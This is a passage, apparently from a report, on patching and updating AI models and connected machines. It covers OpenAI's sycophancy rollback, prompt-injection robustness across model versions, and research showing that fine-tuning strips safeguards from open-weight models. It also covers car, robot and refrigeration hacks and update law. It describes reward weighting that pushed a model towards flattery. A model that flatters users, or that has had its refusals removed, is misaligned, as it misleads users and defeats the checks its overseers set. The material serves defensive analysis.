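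The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. To see how this can happen, suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery. (OpenAI has not published the real proportions.)

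OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, because users liked the answers. A longer staged rollout might also have missed the fault, since user approval was both a measure of success and a likely cause of the fault. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

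The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it ran every copy itself and still had the old weights. Restoring an old version does not fix a flaw that both versions share, such as susceptibility to prompt injection.

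### Security across successive versions

An early study, *Robustness Over Time* (2023), compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen and found that the updated models were no more robust to adversarial questions than their predecessors.

More recent models have improved, but not steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was "somewhat less robust" than Opus 4.7 in several agent tasks, including resisting prompt injection. Safeguards outside the model closed the gap in practice. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded less often against Opus 5 (2.0%) than against Opus 4.8 (5.5%), according to Anthropic figures quoted by Schneier on Security. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, barely improved on GPT-5.5.

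The largest of these comparisons measures the security of the code that models write, not their resistance to attack. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave the CWEval tasks to 32 models from seven families and tested 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest of three releases produced more code that both worked and was secure than the first. But every family still produced working code that failed the security tests. Among the newest flagship models, the share of such programs ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

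Some weaknesses returned after earlier versions had nearly eliminated them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code almost never had integer overflows, which occur when a number grows too large for its storage space, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's code had the highest rate among the newest models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 categories where models failed most often.

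One regression came from a more elaborate solution to a simple task. Older models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote text-search code that looked for the exact words. The newest models from these companies wrote code that treated the search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can make such a search use up the computer's resources.

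These results show what can happen to a customer who switches to the latest version, but they don't isolate the effect of repairing an old model, because successive releases are often newly trained models.

### Silent updates and pinned versions

Customers do not always know that a model has changed, so they may rely on product tests run with a version they no longer use. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and its release notes gave too little information. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

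Some developers let customers pin a version, which means they can keep using one dated model until they choose to switch. Pinning prevents unexpected changes but delays repairs, so the customer faces much the same choice as the owner of an unpatched server. The developer may eventually retire the old version. It may also change the filters around a pinned model, which can alter the product's behaviour even though the weights stay the same.

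A careful customer can keep using the pinned version while testing the new one on the customer's own tasks and on attacks that worked before. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend repeating security checks after every model change. Developers' published figures cannot replace these checks. VentureBeat compared what companies disclosed about prompt injection for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI did not give separate attack success rates for different kinds of agent or show how the rates rose with repeated attempts. Google reported improvements over earlier models without absolute rates for each kind of agent.

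### Open weights and the limits of recall

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can remove the download page and release a better version, but existing copies still work and anyone can upload them again. People who run their own copy can also remove its filters. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that jailbreaks and other weaknesses in such models "can't be patched", because the defender no longer hosts the weights. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

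Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to suppress a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless material could weaken the refusals too, so a company adapting a model to its own documents might weaken them by accident. One explanation is that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Jain and colleagues (2023) described its effect as a thin "wrapper" around those abilities, which further fine-tuning can remove.

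Researchers responded with training methods meant to make safeguards resist tampering. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning while the developer trains the model, then adjusts the weights to make that attack less effective. Papers on such defences often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. When other teams attacked these defences, none lasted more than several hundred steps.

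In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder filter used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those the classifier judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

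The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That attack took about 17 hours on two server GPUs, so a well-funded group could run a much larger one. The models still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material.

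Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence or combination of defences held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the information. The tests also used fairly harmless biology questions as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. Filtering is unlikely to do much against prompt injection, because obeying a hidden instruction requires no special knowledge that a developer could filter out.

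Later work confirmed that the other defences are weak. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by at most 10%. On a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The defence TAR lowered the worst harmful compliance score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though two larger ones were just as easy to tamper with.

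| Safeguard | Adversarial fine-tuning it withstood | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Very little | A few harmful examples |
| Earlier tamper-resistant training, in tests by other teams | From a few dozen to several hundred steps | Longer fine-tuning |
| Booster, on one model after tuning against the attack | Up to 64 steps, with 2% harmful data | Full-strength fine-tuning |
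| Filtered training data in *Deep Ignorance* | 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens | Fine-tuning combined with supplied information |

The step counts are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different models, data and amounts of text per step. An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two published defences failed against simpler methods because the harmful knowledge was still in the model.

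### Outside inspection and local repair

Open weights also make some repairs easier. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, warns that nobody can roll back all the copies of a released model, but adds that open weights let researchers around the world address flaws in models that few of them could afford to build. Outsiders need the weights to measure resistance to tampering the way Hossain and colleagues did, or to check a model for signs of a backdoor in its weights.

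An organisation with its own copy of a model can fine-tune it, add filters and keep a tested version indefinitely. A hospital could do this without sending patient records to the developer, and the developer could not silently update the hospital's copy. Open models need not be worse at security, either. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that all five open-weight families in their study had significantly narrowed the gap between working code and secure code.

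Whether people install a repair depends on whom the flaw harms. A company whose agent obeys hidden instructions has good reason to install a better model, though slow patching of ordinary software suggests that many companies would delay. Someone who wants a model's help to make a weapon has no reason to install a safeguard that blocks such help, and needs only one unrepaired copy. Local repair is therefore a reasonable answer to prompt injection and known backdoors, but a safeguard against deliberate misuse of an open-weight model has to be in the weights before the developer publishes them.

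## Updating cars, robots and medical devices

A developer can undo a bad chatbot update with little harm done, but if an update disables a car's brakes, the car may crash before the maker can restore the old version. Cars, robots and medical devices can't always stop for an update, and changes to their software may need new safety approval. Many stay in use for years after their makers stop writing patches.

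A 2017 pacemaker update shows how hard it can be to decide whether to install a security fix. Abbott had to fix a flaw that could have let someone near a patient drain the pacemaker's battery or change its pacing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the fix for about 465,000 devices in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a simple backup mode. Based on earlier updates, the FDA expected 0.161% of devices (about 750 if all were updated) to return to the old software after an incomplete update and 0.003% (about 14) to stop working altogether. The FDA knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed, so it left the decision to patients and their doctors.

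### The Jeep recall

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes taking control of some functions of a standard 2014 Jeep Cherokee remotely. Carmakers had previously answered warnings about hacking by pointing out that an attacker needed physical access to the car. According to a US government advisory, ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), the Jeep's entertainment system accepted connections from elsewhere on Sprint's mobile network without checking who was connecting. The entertainment system could also send commands to other parts of the car, including the brakes and steering.

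The two researchers worked with Fiat Chrysler for nearly nine months before they published. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), gives the order of the repairs. On 16 July 2015 the company offered a software update that owners could download to a USB stick or have a dealer install. On 22 July Sprint closed the open port on its network. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1,416,903 vehicles and planned to mail USB sticks to their owners, with letters to go out between late August and the end of September.

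Sprint's change ended the long-range threat to every car at once, without owners having to do anything. It did not repair the cars, which remained vulnerable to an attacker within about 30 metres. The company estimated that the remaining risk was limited to the roughly 3% of owners who paid for the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, or some 42,000 cars.

Repair by USB stick has security problems of its own. ICS-CERT advised drivers not to insert media of unknown origin into their cars, but the recall depended on drivers inserting a stick that came in the post. RCR Wireless reports that owners sued over the download, claiming that an attacker could alter the file because the connection was unencrypted. A car that checked for a valid digital signature before installing anything would reject both a forged stick and an altered download.

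### Robots that can infect their neighbours

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in four robot models from the Chinese company Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the robots, which owners connect to Wi-Fi by sending a network name and password over Bluetooth, accepted these details from anyone who could encrypt the word "unitree" with a certain key. Every robot used the same key, and Makris had already published it. An attacker could send a command in place of the network name, and the robot would run it with full permissions.

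Since the robots have Bluetooth transmitters, an infected one could find and infect others nearby. Makris warned that an attacker could also block new firmware (the software built into the device), which would prevent the repair.

Unitree was slow to respond. The researchers had contacted it in May, and it stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, it said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". The company had paid some attention to security. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called the security design of Unitree's G1 humanoid the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, apart from weaknesses such as the shared keys. They also found that the G1 sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator.

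Security practice varies a good deal between robot makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of six platforms, describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely used security benchmark and reports that Unitree's flaws affect its entire fleet.

Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, also broke into the G1 in 2026, as Paganini (2026) describes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. Anyone within Bluetooth range could get the robot's secret key in encrypted form, and Unitree's servers would decrypt it for any customer without checking who owned the robot. With the key and a second flaw in the robot's Bluetooth program, Laflamme could take full control. He warned that an attacker could switch off collision detection on the roughly 90-pound robot or replace its AI models with backdoored ones.

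This time Unitree cooperated and paid him a $5,000 reward. He reported the flaws in May, and by 6 August the company had added the missing ownership check to its servers. That blocks the easy way to get a key, much as Sprint blocked the long-range attack on the Jeep by closing a port. The flaws in the robot itself need new firmware, which takes longer to write and has to reach each machine.

Laflamme showed that one G1 could attack another, but he tested only two robots in one room. How far an infection would spread depends on how many robots are within range of each other. There would probably be very few in an office lobby, but there could be dozens in a warehouse.

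### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers switched refrigeration systems across France into defrost mode. The finance minister told Parliament that the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to The Korea Times' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says* (2026). In ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, the manager of a shop near Bordeaux thinks the attack there began at about 11pm. Nobody noticed until 4am, when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded. The cold room had reached 50°C, which set off the sprinklers.

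The machines were ordinary controllers, and specialists found no sign that the attackers had used AI. But the attacks are a clear recent example of what happens when hardware outlives its software support. Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, said that most of the affected equipment no longer received software or security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). In *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*, the security company Claroty describes flaws it had earlier found in a newer Danfoss controller. Danfoss fixed that model with new firmware, but ITPro reports that the fix did not appear to cover the older version.

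Even supported controllers can be slow to update. A security engineer quoted in Yeni Safak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* said technicians have to update some systems by plugging a USB stick into each device. Refrigerators also have to run continuously, which leaves little time for maintenance.

On 13 October Danfoss told customers to take their systems offline or put them behind a secure connection. Three weeks after the first attack, a second wave hit more than 100 sites in at least ten other countries, according to Eurasia Review. IO+'s *Dutch cooling systems also targeted in a cyberattack* (2026) reports that the victims included at least 17 Dutch companies whose systems were still on an unsecured network with a default password. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* cites a count of nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration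 systems in 99 countries.

How the attackers got in is unconfirmed, according to Eurasia Review. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the French systems had direct internet connections and default passwords, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). If the attackers logged in with a default password, no patch for a software flaw would have stopped them.

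Supermarkets had good reasons to connect their refrigerators. European law requires timestamped temperature records and an alarm, and a connection also allows remote maintenance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. But a controller can send temperature readings without accepting commands from the internet. The Swedish chain ICA said that all 23 of its affected shops had connected their equipment outside its central network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

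Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) reports that a Belgian refrigeration contractor told the news agency Belga a thorough repair would require physical changes to the units as well as new software. He did not specify the changes, but one could be a separate thermostat that cuts power to the defrost heater above a set temperature, whatever commands the controller receives. Cars and robots can have similar protection, such as a mechanical brake or a fixed limit on a motor's force.

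### A safe vehicle update, step by step

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the brakes, the locks and the entertainment system. Uptane, a standard for updating them securely, adapts The Update Framework to cars. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls it the current industry standard. Together with the usual precautions for installing software, an Uptane update works like this:

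1. Each control unit signs a report of the software it is running. One of the more powerful units, the Primary, collects the reports and sends them to the carmaker.
2. The carmaker's Director repository checks the reports, looks the car up in a database, and works out which new files are compatible with each other and with that car. It signs a list of them for that car alone.
3. The Primary downloads the files and compares the list with a second source, the Image repository. There the carmaker and its suppliers have signed the hash and length of every genuine file. The Primary rejects any file on which the two repositories disagree, and any that is older than the installed version.
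4. The other control units, called Secondaries, make their own checks. Powerful ones repeat the full comparison, while weak ones check only the Director's signature.
5. A unit with enough storage writes the new software to a second partition (a separate section of its storage) while the old software keeps running from the first.
6. Once the car is parked with enough battery power and the driver has agreed, the unit restarts from the second partition. If the new software fails to start properly, the unit goes back to the first.
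7. Each unit signs a new report, so the carmaker knows which cars still have the old software.

Keeping the repositories separate limits the damage a stolen key can do. The Director has to sign a new list whenever a car asks, so its key must be online, where it is easier to steal. Suppliers sign their files rarely and can keep their keys offline. A thief with the Director's key could still choose among genuine files, but could not make a unit that performs the full checks accept malware, because the Image repository would have no record of it.

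Weak units don't have this protection. Uptane's deployment guide warns that a thief who has the Director's key and can send messages on the car's internal network could install malware on a unit that checks only the Director's signature. Such units also have no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key. Saving money on chips therefore makes these units less secure, and carmakers should avoid it for units that control the brakes or steering.

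Every unit also needs a trustworthy clock. If an attacker can set it back, the car may treat an expired list as current and miss later repairs. The guide advises against setting the clock by GPS, because attackers can fake its signals.

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) mentions a mathematical proof about Uptane 2.0 and a simulated attack that placed malicious firmware in Uptane repositories. These results are probably compatible, since the standard assumes that no attacker controls both repositories. Like The Update Framework, Uptane doesn't protect against malware that enters while the maker is building the software.

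The second partition helps only with faults that show up when the software starts. A new driving model that brakes slightly too late in heavy rain would start normally and pass every signature check. Engineers can look for such a fault by running the new model in shadow mode, where it receives the same camera images as the old one and computes its own decisions but doesn't control the car. They can then study the cases where the two models disagree. Shadow mode can't show how other drivers would react to the new model, so the maker would still need to release it in stages.

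### What the law requires

Several laws now govern product security and updates, with different dates.

| Rule | What it covers | Main security or update duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, lorries and buses in countries that apply it, including the EU | A certified process for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
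| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicles with updatable software in those countries | A certified update process and safe installation | Same EU dates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most products with software and a data connection, but not cars or medical devices | Security updates for a stated support period | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Protection against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples | Listed uses from 2 December 2027, AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |
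| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 524B | New applications for connected medical devices | A plan for finding and patching flaws, and a list of software components | Since March 2023 |

Regulation 156 turns several of the precautions above into legal requirements. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The car must have enough power to finish the update, and the maker must prevent it from being driven during installation if that would be unsafe. The maker must also check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the maker may need further approval before releasing it. The United States does not apply these regulations. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall if a safety defect appears later.

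Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. This reporting duty covers products already on the market. The duty to supply security updates does not normally cover products sold before December 2027, so the Act will not require patches for the old refrigeration controllers.

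The Act requires a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If they are likely to use it for longer, the maker must take that into account. Once released, each security update must remain available for at least ten years.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. Separate cybersecurity duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. For cars, the AI Act leaves most of the detail to future vehicle rules.

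Approval is a particular problem for medical AI, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. The FDA generally doesn't require a new application for a patch that only strengthens a device's security, but a retrained diagnostic model might need one. US law therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan contains the changes the maker expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks.

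For example, a company whose program finds tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might allow each new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one on a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms. If a version meets those conditions, the company can release it without another application. The EU AI Act contains a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale. These plans work for changes that a maker can foresee. They are less useful when someone discovers a new kind of attack, because the retraining needed to counter it may fall outside the plan.

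### Automatic updates or the owner's choice

The case for automatic updates is strongest when an unpatched machine endangers other people. A car owner who ignores a security update mailed on a USB stick puts other road users at risk, and an unpatched robot can spread malware to a neighbour's robot. Owners tend to patch slowly even when nothing prevents them. Automatic security updates would reach people who never read the maker's notices, including those who don't know that their refrigerator contains a computer.

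But compulsory updates give the maker, and anyone who takes over its update channel, power over every machine. CrowdStrike's faulty file shows how much damage one mistake can do, even though most of the machines it crashed were stationary. A similar mistake could be more dangerous in machines that move. A maker could also use a security update to remove a feature or collect more data. An owner who disconnects a Unitree G1 to stop it from sending out sensor data may also cut it off from software fixes.

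The Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates to be on by default where they are suitable, but users must be able to postpone them or switch them off easily. Where technically feasible, makers must also provide security updates separately from new features, which removes one good reason for refusing the updates. The Act's preamble exempts products for professional and industrial settings from the automatic update rules where such an update could interrupt operations.

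This is a sensible default for a household robot. For a pacemaker, the patient bears nearly all the risk of both the flaw and the update, so the patient and doctor should keep the final say. For a car on public roads, there is a good argument for letting the owner choose when to install a critical repair but not refuse it indefinitely. If the owner misses the deadline, the car could lose its internet connection instead of its ability to drive, which would protect others from a remote attack without stranding anyone.

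Makers can often block attacks by changing a network or server before any update reaches the machines. Sprint closed a port and Unitree changed its servers, both without installing anything on a car or robot. Such changes can take effect quickly, are easy to reverse and avoid the risk of an interrupted installation. They are possible only where attacks pass through a network or server that the maker or a partner controls. The refrigeration controllers accepted connections directly from the internet, so each shop had to act for itself. The owner of a butcher's shop in Athens found his refrigeration unit set to 150°C, and The Korea Times reports that he and others switched off their units' Wi-Fi.

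### Machines without a maker's support

When support ends, the machine usually keeps working and its known flaws remain. Suppose a company sells the same number of machines every year, each lasts L years, and each gets security updates for its first s years. Once sales have gone on for long enough, the share of working machines without support is

1 − s/L.

If machines last 15 years and get five years of updates, two thirds of those in use are unsupported. With 12 years of updates, the share falls to one fifth. A support period that is generous for a phone can therefore be far too short for a car or an industrial refrigerator.

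Supporting a product for longer costs money. Besides writing patches, the maker has to keep old test machines, the programs that build the old software, and engineers who understand it. Old chips may also lack the memory for newer protections, and a company legally required to provide support can still go bankrupt.

When a maker ends support, someone else could take over fixing the software. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act suggests that makers consider releasing their source code at that point, either to the public or to companies that promise to handle flaws. The code alone may not be enough, because a machine that accepts only software signed by its maker will reject anyone else's patch. The maker would also have to let owners approve a new signing key, with a safeguard, such as a switch inside the case, to prevent a remote attacker from approving one. For cars and medical devices,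 the new maintainer might also need safety approval.

If no new maintainer takes over, owners can take the machine off the internet or put it behind a device that blocks incoming commands. The French authorities advised this for the refrigeration controllers, and it suits any machine that can do its main job offline. The maker could help with a final update that switches off remote control. A refrigerator would still keep food cold and a car would still drive, but their owners would lose remote maintenance.

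A robot that depends on an AI model running on its maker's servers may stop working if those servers close. Even if the robot can be switched to a model on its own chips, there may be nobody left to retrain that model when someone finds a new way to manipulate it.
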